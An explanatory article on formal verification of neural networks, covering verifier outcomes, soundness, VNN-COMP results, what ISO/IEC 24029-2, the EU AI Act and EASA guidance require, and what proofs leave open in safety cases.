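# Formal Verification of Neural Networks: What Standards Ask and What Verifiers Can Deliver

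## What a verifier proves and where standards use it

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to show that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. The program that attempts the proof is a *verifier*. The verifier Reluplex dates from 2017 and was, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the first solver of its type for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to prove ten properties of ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions.

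More than ten verifiers now compete with one another, and standards have begun to cover the methods they use. In August 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have issued guidance on certifying systems that contain such networks. So some engineers now have to produce proofs about neural networks, and some assessors have to judge them. Assessors need to know whether a system is safe enough to use, but a verifier's proof addresses a much narrower question.

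### Networks and properties

A feed-forward neural network applies a series of simple calculations to a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets, and passes each result through an *activation function*. Layer *i* computes z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the offsets, and σ is the activation function. Training sets the weights and offsets. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

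The arithmetic is simple, but the number of combinations makes the problem hard. Each ReLU unit is either off (it outputs zero) or on (it outputs its input unchanged), so a network with 300 of them, the size of one ACAS Xu network, has up to 2^300 on/off patterns.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two ReLU units and one output y. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and y is their sum, which is the absolute value of x. For x = 0.4 the units give 0.4 and 0, and for x = −0.4 they give 0 and 0.4, so y is 0.4 in both cases.

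A *property* is a formal statement about such a function f. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

or in words: for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y. For the small network, X could be all numbers from −1 to 1 and Y all numbers up to 1.5. The property is then true, because the absolute value never exceeds 1 on that range.

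The most familiar property for classifiers is *local robustness*. Here X contains every input within a small distance ε, the *perturbation radius*, of a chosen input x₀. Under the usual measure of distance, each input value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Y contains every output in which the desired label scores higher than any other label.

Liu and colleagues let the engineer specify the "desired label". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) instead require the label that the network already gives to x₀. If the network mistakes a truck for a car, a verifier can correctly prove this second version of the property, and the proof then shows that the network makes the same mistake on every input in the region around x₀.

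A *global property*, by contrast, covers the whole range of permitted inputs and does not depend on chosen points.

### Testing points and proving statements about sets

The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that takes an image and returns a label such as "car" or "airplane". Given an image that the network labels "car", would the label change if someone altered the pixels slightly?

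CIFAR-10 is a public collection of photographs in ten classes, such as cars and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If every value can change by at most two, which a person would struggle to see, each has up to five possible settings. A single photograph therefore has up to 5^3072 such neighbours, or about 10^2147.

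A tester picks some of these neighbours, runs the network on each and looks at the label. If the network labels ten thousand of them "car", the tester knows those labels and can make a statistical estimate about the other neighbours. That estimate may be quite good for random noise, but it is a poor guide to adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for because the network gets them wrong.

A verifier works on the whole set at once. It can, for example, compute upper and lower limits, layer by layer, on the network's values for every image in the set. If the lower limit on the score for "car" is above the upper limit for every other label, then no image in the set can get another label, including images that nobody tested. ISO/IEC's introduction likewise says that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, but that proving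 it takes formal analysis.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, gives test and verification results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for provable robustness. In testing, the network labeled 8,354 of 10,000 images correctly. A verifier called α,β-CROWN proved for 6,604 of these images that changing each pixel value by up to two steps would not change the correct label. For another 658, it reached no answer in 1,000 seconds. That leaves roughly 1,092 images that count as correct in the test score, although the network mislabels a nearly identical version of each.

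### Three outcomes

Those figures contain all the answers a verifier can give: a proof, a *counterexample* (a concrete input that violates the property), or *undecided*.

The absolute-value network shows how each of them arises. Take the property that y is at most 1.5 for all x from −1 to 1. A quick method bounds each ReLU unit's output between 0 and 1 and adds the two upper limits, which gives an upper limit of 2 for y. This limit is correct but exceeds 1.5, so the method has neither proved the property nor found a violation, and the case is undecided. The limit is loose because the method does not account for the fact that the two units are never on together.

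The verifier can now split the range at zero. When x is negative the first unit is off, and when x is positive the second unit is off. In both cases y is at most 1, which satisfies the property, so the verifier has a proof. Splitting a problem and bounding the pieces is called *branch and bound*, and the strongest verifiers rely on it.

Finally, a tighter property could require y to be at most 0.9. The input x = 1 gives y = 1, which is a counterexample. Anyone can check it by running the network once.

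### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves each property it accepts or finds a counterexample. The quick method above is sound but incomplete, and adding branch and bound lets it settle the case.

Researchers define "sound" and "complete" differently, so an assessor who finds "complete" in a tool's description should ask what the developer meant. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition of soundness, which requires counterexamples as well as proofs to be genuine. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. A program that only searches for counterexamples, and returns "true" whenever it finds none, is complete in this sense, as they point out,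 but its "true" results prove nothing.

A complete verifier is also guaranteed to settle every property only if it has unlimited time. In the contest report's results for six image classifiers with 10,000 properties each, α,β-CROWN, running as a complete verifier, failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 properties within the limit of 1,000 seconds per property. On the worst of the six networks, it left 14.33% undecided.

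For an assessor, soundness matters far more than completeness. An undecided case is inconvenient but visible, and the engineer can allow more computing time, retrain the network, add tests or restrict how people use the system. A false counterexample is also easy to detect, since running the network on it once exposes the error. But a false proof looks exactly like a true one, and the engineer may respond to it by cutting back testing in the region it supposedly covers, where tests might have caught the error.

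The contest's organizers built this asymmetry into their scoring. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Answering therefore gains points on average only if the tool has a better than 93.75% chance of being right, and an assessor of aircraft software would want a much higher chance than that. The organizers usually don't know the true answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof can escape the penalty if no other tool refutes it.

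Avionics rules require a formal analysis to be sound. DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a tool vendor's summary of the rules, an analysis counts as formal under DO-333 only if it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true".

### Standards, guidance and law

Whether anyone has to supply such a proof depends on two things: what kind of document mentions it, and which verb the document uses.

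An *international standard*, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, is a text that national standards bodies have agreed on through ISO, IEC or a similar organization. Such standards are voluntary. A company follows one because it wants to claim conformity, because a customer's contract requires it, or because a regulator or law refers to it. A *technical specification* can also contain requirements, but its subject is still developing or the committee has not reached full agreement. A *technical report* (TR) provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the companion to 24029-2, surveys techniques for assessing robustness, so a company cannot claim conformity to it.

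*Regulator's guidance* comes from an authority that can refuse approval, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It describes the evidence the authority expects from applicants. An applicant can usually propose another approach, but then has to persuade the authority that it is as good. A *law* binds everyone within its scope.

Writers on verification often blur these differences. For example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the initial EASA and FAA guidance as setting out the agencies' "requirements" for future certification. Readers who need to know what is compulsory have to check the guidance itself.

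There the verbs carry the force. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in a newsletter on occupational safety and standardization, set out the conventions. "Shall" marks a requirement, from which no deviation is permissible. "Should" marks a recommendation, one possibility among several. "May" gives permission. Consider three versions of an invented clause:

- "The developer *shall* prove local robustness for every test image." A developer with 658 undecided images does not conform.
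- "The developer *should* prove local robustness for every test image." The same developer can conform, though it would be wise to write down why the proofs are missing and what replaced them.
- "The developer *may* use formal proof to assess local robustness." A developer who only ran tests conforms just as well.

A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who have adopted the standard in some way. A "should" marks optional content, but Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that in a claim for damages, a judge or a contractual partner could decide that the company ought to have known that content and followed it.

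### Safety cases

A proof usually reaches an assessor as part of a *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. One remedy was a duty to argue explicitly that a plant was safe.

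Suppose an engineer uses local robustness proofs like the 6,604 above to claim that camera noise will not make a vehicle's classifier miss a car. The engineer also has to argue that real noise stays below two steps per value, that the test images resemble what the camera will see on the road, that the vehicle's computer runs the same network, and that the verifier worked properly. The proofs support none of these claims. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that a compelling argument must be indefeasible, which means roughly that no later discovery should overturn it. The engineer's argument can fail that standard on any of these claims even if every proof is valid.

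### Questions that a proof leaves open

Local robustness proofs cover only small regions around chosen inputs. The aviation guidance, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarizes it, calls for evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the full set of conditions the system is specified to operate in. Some verification problems do cover an entire input space. One set in the contest requires safety conditions to hold in every state of a simple control system, but those systems have only two to six state variables, while a tiny photograph has 3,072 input values.

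The contest includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that a verifier can prove anything useful about it. What a verifier can prove also depends on the property, not only on the parameter count. For the large classifier, some properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values.

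An assessor also has to ask which implementation the proof covers. Verifiers generally model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

A verifier can have bugs even if its algorithm is sound. To help catch them, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed 100 artificial problems to the contest. He constructed them so that the property being checked was known to hold in half and fail in the other half. Any verifier that gets one wrong has a bug. The right answers for real networks aren't known beforehand, so an assessor needs another reason to trust the proof.

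## What ISO/IEC 24029-2 and European AI standards ask

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods, is 23 pages long. Its first edition, published in August 2023, was still current three years later.

The original proposal for the project, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 24029-2*, argues that testing is inadequate because a network's performance on some inputs is a poor guide to its performance on others, and nobody can test every input. It lists questions that an engineer has to answer: which property the system needs, how to translate it into terms that formal methods can prove, which method suits it, and how to express the result at a higher level. Its list doesn't include how much the engineer has to prove before the network is good enough, and the published requirements on robustness properties don't specify this either.

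Clause 5 contains those requirements, Clause 6 covers methods, and Clause 7 covers the stages of a system's life. The free preview includes all of Clause 5 and the start of Clause 6, so anyone can check the most important verbs without buying the document.

### Describing the domain

In the published edition, a *domain* is the set of possible inputs to a network, characterized by attributes of the environment. ISO/IEC gives the example of a face-capture system, whose attributes could include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a requirement that more than 70% of the face be visible.

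A developer *shall* determine the domain by clearly defined attributes. Three related points are only recommendations: the description should be sufficient for the system's task, the training data should be representative of the data the system will meet in use, and the robustness specification should put bounds on the attributes. A developer could therefore clearly define "lighting" as an attribute, set no limits on it, and still meet the requirement. But a verifier needs a definite set of inputs, so this description would be of little use for verification.

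A domain can be very large. ISO/IEC notes that there are at most 256^(3n) colour images with n pixels at the usual eight bits per colour. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have only 1,024 pixels, that is about 10^7398 images. The 10,000 neighbourhoods in the contest example, with changes of up to two steps per value, together contain at most about 10^2151 images. Almost all the rest are meaningless static, so we can infer little about risk from the comparison. But it does show why "all valid images" is a poor description of a domain, and why a developer has to find attributes that pick out the images a camera would produce.

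### Four kinds of property

Clause 5 gives a non-exhaustive list of four kinds of robustness property. *Stability*, the closest to local robustness, means that the output stays the same while the inputs vary over a domain. *Sensitivity* concerns how much the output changes, which suits networks that predict a number.

*Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. For instance, a developer might check whether the pixels that most influence the label "vehicle" lie on the wheels. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts can disagree about such results and suggests a vote as one way to settle disagreements. Relevance therefore fits awkwardly with mathematical proof, because people may still have to decide whether a rigorously computed ranking is acceptable.

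*Reachability* applies to a network that acts repeatedly on its environment. For a collision-avoidance network, the developer would ask whether the aircraft can ever reach a collision state. Answering this requires a model of the environment in addition to the network, and inaccuracies in that model can make the answer wrong.

The table separates the published requirements from the recommendations.

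| Property | What the developer *shall* do | What the developer *should* do |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Express such a property in order to prove good performance under noise; define the domain, the output values and the expected property | Use it where behaviour is regular, and not on chaotic systems |
| Sensitivity | Define the domain and the thresholds; analyse a domain when checking that the network stays bounded | No "should" in the text |
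| Relevance | No requirement, except when comparing networks | Use it for tasks that people can also do; present the domain and the expected results, or at least a method for judging the results |
| Reachability | No requirement addressed to the developer | Satisfy the criterion for a given set of initial states |

For the first three properties, a developer who compares networks also has to use the same task, domain and objective for each.

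All of these requirements concern how a developer describes, runs or compares assessments, and none requires the network to pass them. The closest is the reachability recommendation, which uses "should", but it lets the developer choose the initial states or use formal methods to find the states from which the network succeeds.

### Changes since the draft

National bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022) between July and October 2022. Several of its verbs differ from those in the published edition. Drafts of standards circulate for years, and engineers sometimes quote them as if they were final.

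In the draft, a domain "needs to be" determined by clearly defined attributes to be of practical use. The published edition uses "shall" instead and drops the condition about practical use. ISO/IEC made the same change to the rules for comparing networks on stability.

By contrast, the edit to the sensitivity requirement loosened it. Under the draft, a developer "shall" apply sensitivity analysis to a whole domain to show that the network stays bounded, which a strict assessor could have read as making the analysis mandatory. The published requirement applies only when a developer uses sensitivity analysis for this purpose.

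Some edits made the text worse. In the draft, changes in weather or lighting are not expected to alter the network's *output*, which a verifier can check, but the published edition replaces "output" with "robustness", which is much harder to interpret. The draft also defined a "model", in the sense used in model checking, as the formal expression of a theory. The published edition gives that definition to "model checking", which is actually a technique for checking whether a system meets its specification. A supplier that quotes the standard's definitions in a contract should probably write its own for "model checking".

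### Choosing a method

ISO/IEC begins Clause 6 with the network's architecture, because the available methods depend on it.

For *piecewise linear* networks, such as those built from ReLU units, the options include solvers that look for an input violating the property, and methods such as CROWN that compute bounds on the output. For *binarized* networks, whose activations are all binary, a program can translate the whole network into a logical formula whose solutions are the network's input-output pairs. A solver can then search for a pair that violates the property.

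The advice on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, needs more care. One option is to train a simpler machine with a finite number of states to imitate the network, and then check the imitation. But the introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls for a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system", and training an imitation does not guarantee that. If the imitation lacks one of the network's bad behaviours, the check can succeed even though the property is false for the network. An assessor who receives such a proof should ask for evidence that the imitation covers everything the network can do. ISO/IEC 24029-2 also mentions abstract interpretation, which works with sets of values that are meant to contain every value the network can take. This avoids the problem if the verifier is sound.

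For *transformers*, the architecture behind modern language models, ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes a method that splits each layer into smaller operations and verifies them in turn. It calls the self-attention layers, which let each part of the input affect the others, the most challenging part. This is in tension with the introduction, which says that formal methods can have scaling problems but are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". That claim may be true in the sense that someone has verified a small example of each type, but it doesn't mean a verifier will finish on a particular company's network.

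For a given architecture, the choice of verification method is mostly a trade-off between precision and computation. In its summary of the standard, iTeh, which sells the text, recommends solvers where exact reasoning is feasible and abstract interpretation where the developer needs to scale up and can accept looser bounds.

Clause 7 then goes through design and development, verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The design stage covers which features the network has learned to recognize and how separable its classes are. The verification stage covers the effect of perturbations and "Covering parts of the input domain", a realistic scope given the size of most domains. Monitoring covers robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness over time.

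### What the developer has to decide

The standard gives few numbers. Clause 5 doesn't specify a maximum or minimum network size, a pass mark, or the share of inputs for which a developer must obtain a proof. It doesn't set a perturbation radius, although an example uses rotations of up to 5 degrees. Developers must set sensitivity thresholds, but they choose the values.

Leaving the radius open is defensible up to a point, because a sensible radius for a medical scanner depends on the scanner, and a committee writing for every industry could not choose it. But two suppliers can then follow the same clause and produce evidence of very different strength. One might prove stability for changes of up to half a brightness step around ten easy images, and the other for changes of up to eight steps around ten thousand difficult ones.

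The deployment clause, 7.4, deals with changes to a network's arithmetic, such as its numerical precision, and to the order of its calculations. Both can alter the network's results, as the single-precision example in the previous section showed. But a stability criterion does not have to state which arithmetic the proof assumed, so a customer has to ask.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 contains very little about whether the verifier can be trusted. Its table of contents lists no clause on tool qualification, and its 18 defined terms include neither "sound" nor "complete". Under the avionics supplement DO-333, however, an analysis must be sound to count as formal. A supplier who needs evidence that the verifier works has to find rules for that evidence in another document.

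### The rest of the 24029 series

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is the survey of techniques mentioned earlier and covers statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 3 is about statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of it in December 2025, and the comment period ran from 2 February to 27 March 2026.

Part 3 is much stricter than Part 2 about defining success in advance. It requires organizations to specify robustness objectives at the very start of a project. For methods that give a pass or fail, organizations must also set a threshold before the assessment, though its value is again up to them. The system counts as robust if its failure rate, performance drop or probability of violation is below that threshold.

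The draft also compares the two approaches fairly. It says that formal methods can be sound but may be incomplete, while the statistical methods it describes are not sound but can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. "Explore" must mean "sample" here, since no test can cover all 10^7398 images. When a network moves to deployment hardware, the draft recommends statistical tests to check whether it still meets its earlier thresholds under the new arithmetic. A developer with proofs about the original network would also benefit from those tests.

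### Article 15 of the AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act can give voluntary standards force. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial inputs.

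Article 15 doesn't mention formal verification or set a numerical level of robustness. A provider could use proofs as part of its evidence, or rely on tests and argue that they are enough.

The duties do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, lawmakers moved the start date for standalone uses, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and recruitment, to 2 December 2027. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product covered by EU safety legislation, such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

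The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal duties the standard covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't get this status automatically.

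### The European drafts

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European organizations CEN and CENELEC, is writing these standards. It collaborated on the published edition of ISO/IEC 24029-2 and has considered adopting the text unchanged as a European standard. However, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* is listed as "in development", and the last dated step in the listing is from January 2023. Part 1 already has a European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which came out in December 2023.

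The main project for Article 15 is prEN 18229, a set of drafts called the AI trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, links it to the Commission's requests on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 originally covered both subjects. A comment period on the Part 2 draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

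JTC 21 then seems to have split the work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that a separate Part 5 on robustness began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same start date for a new Part 4 on accuracy. Part 2 now covers transparency, although DIN still lists it under its old title. Citing "prEN 18229-2" as the European robustness standard is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

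DIN's entry for the robustness part contains a title, a start date and a working group, but no abstract or reference to formal methods. Suppliers therefore can't yet tell whether Europe will require proofs. The cybersecurity draft, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along and went to CEN's members for comment in May.

The robustness part is also short of time. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already included robustness among its areas. By DIN's dates, Part 2 will take about 16 months from the start of the project to its January 2027 draft. If Part 5 takes as long, its draft will appear in December 2027, the month in which the first high-risk duties begin. JTC 21 may well go faster, since it can reuse the earlier text on robustness, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether it will. The European Ombudsman's November notice, *Commission asked to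 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), concerns this problem.

### Functional safety

Functional safety engineers assess whether the parts of a system meant to prevent harm will do so when needed, which is a different question from robustness. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in such systems, but as a technical report it cannot require anyone to use formal methods.

TS 22440 matters more to whether proofs will become compulsory, because a technical specification can contain requirements. A 2024 fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gave its title as "Functional safety and AI systems – Requirements" and listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. It is unclear from the title whether any of the requirements concern formal proof.

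The scope of a related ISO/IEC draft, DTS 42119-3 on verification and validation analysis of AI systems, lists formal methods alongside simulation and evaluation. The draft offers "guidance on processes", which suggests that developers will still choose among these methods.

### What a supplier can claim

Suppose the supplier of the CIFAR-10 classifier from the previous section wants to cite ISO/IEC 24029-2. It could write something like this:

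> We assessed the network's stability using formal methods, in accordance with Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023. The domain consists of all images that differ from one of 10,000 listed photographs by at most two brightness steps in each value. The expected property is that the correct label does not change. The verifier proved this property for 6,604 photographs, refuted it for 2,738, and left 658 undecided.

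This defines the domain, the output and the property, as the clause requires. A claim about the whole standard would also require a check against Clauses 6 and 7.

The undecided cases and the 2,738 refuted cases are both compatible with the supplier's claim, because the claim is about how the assessment was carried out, not how well the network did in it. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2 lists "an inconclusive result" among the possible outcomes of a formal method, alongside a proof and a counterexample, and Clause 5 does not require the developer to eliminate such results.

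"The network is stable on this domain" would be a different claim. ISO/IEC describes a stability criterion as establishing whether the property holds within a domain, and an undecided case does not establish that. The supplier therefore cannot claim stability for all 10,000 neighbourhoods if a single photograph is undecided, even when the verifier finds no counterexamples. The supplier could still claim stability for the 6,604 neighbourhoods with proofs.

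An assessor might object even to that, because according to ISO/IEC the criterion must hold "not just for a specific set of examples", and not only for a subset of the domain such as a validation dataset. On a strict reading, proofs around test photographs do not establish a stability criterion for the classifier's real domain, which is whatever its camera will see. The supplier can reply that each neighbourhood is a small domain, and that Clause 5 describes local properties around test images as the more common kind. This reply seems right to the extent that the supplier names the neighbourhoods as the domain. It fails if the supplier shortens the claim to "formally verified under ISO/IEC 24029-2" in a sales brochure.

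Customers who want more than a description can borrow the rule in the Part 3 draft and agree a threshold beforehand, but they also have to agree how to count undecided cases. Suppose the contract allows the property to fail for at most 15% of the 8,354 photographs that the network labels correctly. Roughly 1,092 of them (13%) have a proven counterexample nearby, so the network passes if only those count as failures. If the 658 undecided photographs also count, the figure rises to 21% and the network fails.

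## What aviation guidance asks

ISO/IEC leaves it to suppliers and customers to agree on how much proof is enough. In aviation, an applicant (the company seeking approval for a design) has to convince a certification authority. The authority's engineers expect to follow the reasoning from what the aircraft should do down to individual lines of code, but they can't do this with a neural network.

### Requirements, code and weights

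In conventional avionics development, engineers divide the requirements for an aircraft function into requirements for systems and then for software, and programmers write code to meet them. Reviewers can trace these links in both directions to find requirements that nobody has implemented and code that has no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

A hypothetical requirement might read, "The system shall warn the crew if the landing gear is up below 500 feet." A programmer writes a line of code that compares the altitude with 500, and a reviewer can see what the line is for. If a neural network learned to give the same warning from examples, one of its 50,000 weights might be 0.0371. No requirement would mention that value, and no reviewer could tell whether it should be 0.0372 instead.

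The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on this problem since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation about the standard they are now drafting, lists the assumptions in existing standards that fail for machine learning: that engineers work from explicit requirements and models, that people design software for other people to audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

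The gap is in the weights. EASA still expects requirements for the system as a whole, and the code that multiplies inputs by weights is ordinary software that engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

A verifier partly solves this problem because it checks the behaviour that all the weights produce together. If it proves that the warning sounds for every input with the gear up and the altitude below 500 feet, nobody has to explain an individual weight such as 0.0371. But reviewers of conventional code also look for behaviour that nobody asked for, and this proof would still hold if the network also sounded the warning at cruising altitude.

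### Learning assurance

EASA addresses the traceability problem with *learning assurance*, in which reviewers audit the data, the training and the verification when they can't audit the design line by line. The concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024) gives the details. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems work in a team with people and can act automatically under their oversight.

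The concept paper defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in three results: developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and it generalises and is robust enough. Applicants work towards this in six main steps:

1. They write requirements for the component and define its operational design domain (ODD) as a set of parameters with ranges. For a camera, these could include brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes.
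2. They collect and label data, and check that the data are accurate and representative of the ODD.
3. They choose an architecture, a training method and acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness, and then train the network.
4. They verify the trained network, using test data that they kept out of training.
5. They convert the network into a form that can run on the aircraft's computer.
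6. They verify this version, which EASA calls the *inference model*, and confirm that the verification was complete.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws neural network development as a W because the applicant verifies the network after training and again after conversion.

"ODD" has a narrower meaning here than in the first section. EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and uses "ODD" only for those of the component that contains the network. The two can differ. For example, a designer might restrict the network to weather in which it performs well and have the rest of the system handle all other conditions.

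A network that does well on its training data may still do badly in service. EASA therefore asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on the gap between the error during training and the error in operation. One formula in the concept paper is

gap < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension (a measure of how complicated the patterns are that this family of networks can fit), and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Say that d is 100,000 and δ is 1%. With a million examples the formula gives 0.55, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong more than half the time in service. With a billion examples the limit falls to about 3 percentage points, which is still poor for an aircraft. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.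 For now, it suggests bounds that come from a large test set instead.

A generalisation bound limits the average error over inputs that resemble the data, but it allows individual errors anywhere. A verifier's proof rules out one kind of error for every input in a region, however unlikely the input is, but it doesn't establish how often the system will meet inputs from outside that region.

### The objectives on stability and robustness

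EASA and verifier developers use the word *robustness* differently. For EASA, *stability* concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, while *robustness* concerns adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs. So a proof of what verifier developers call local robustness is mainly evidence of stability in EASA's sense.

The table lists the relevant objectives in EASA's concept paper. "LM" objectives cover the learning steps and "IMP" objectives cover implementation. The last column shows what EASA writes about formal methods in the *anticipated means of compliance*, its provisional advice on how to meet each objective.

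| Objective | What the applicant should do | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse "the stability of the learning algorithms" | No mention |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | No mention |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness "in adverse conditions" | "Promising", but "limited to local evaluations" |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | "Expected to be necessary" |
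| IMP-09 | Verify "the stability of the inference model" | No mention |
| IMP-10 | Verify the inference model's robustness "in adverse conditions" | No mention |

EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13, but a local robustness proof best fits objective LM-12. There, EASA anticipates "verification cases" that cover normal conditions, edge cases and singular points throughout the ODD. EASA does not rule out proving a property around each case instead of running the network on it once, but the applicant would have to propose this.

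In EASA's example for LM-13, a tool uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, to search for inputs that make the network go wrong. The developer adds these inputs to the training data and retrains the network. This is a sensible use of counterexamples, but retraining changes the weights, so the developer then has to repeat every earlier proof.

Under another objective, LM-02, the applicant should set measures of stability and robustness, with acceptable levels for each, as part of the training requirements. The size of the perturbation should be representative of the ODD. This is stricter than Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, under which a supplier can choose a tiny radius without explaining it. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who assumes noise of two brightness steps needs evidence that the aircraft's camera produces no more than that. EASA leaves the numbers to the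 applicant.

### Required, anticipated or optional

Formal methods are one anticipated means of compliance with LM-13 and are optional for the stability objectives, but no objective in the concept paper requires them.

IMP-06 is harder to classify. EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary, so formal methods could be just one example. A few paragraphs earlier, EASA lists three ways to check that conversion has preserved the network's properties: analysing the implementation, getting the same results on the same test data, or using formal methods. An applicant following that list could avoid formal methods completely, but one who plans to do so should probably get EASA's agreement early, because an assessor could reasonably take the later phrase to mean that repeating tests is not enough.

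All the objectives use "should", and EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance at this stage. However, EASA can refer to the material in a *Certification Review Item*, a document for one certification project, and an applicant who receives one can't treat the objectives as mere discussion.

EASA also limits which systems it will consider. Avionics engineers give each item a development assurance level from A, for the most severe consequences of failure, down to E. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, which uses labelled training examples, only up to level C, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones, only up to level D. It also excludes networks that go on learning in service. This exclusion helps verification, because a proof applies to one fixed set of weights.

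The limit at level C weakens the case for demanding proofs now, because the strongest argument for a proof is that a failure could kill people, and EASA doesn't yet accept networks in the most critical functions. EASA says it set the limit because there is little operational experience and because some of the hardest objectives have no anticipated means of compliance at the highest levels. If verifiers could supply those means, they might help raise the limit, so they could matter more for the next generation of applications than for this one.

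### From concept paper to regulation

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference use Issue 2 as the basis. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which reach aviation through Article 108 of the Act, an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation.

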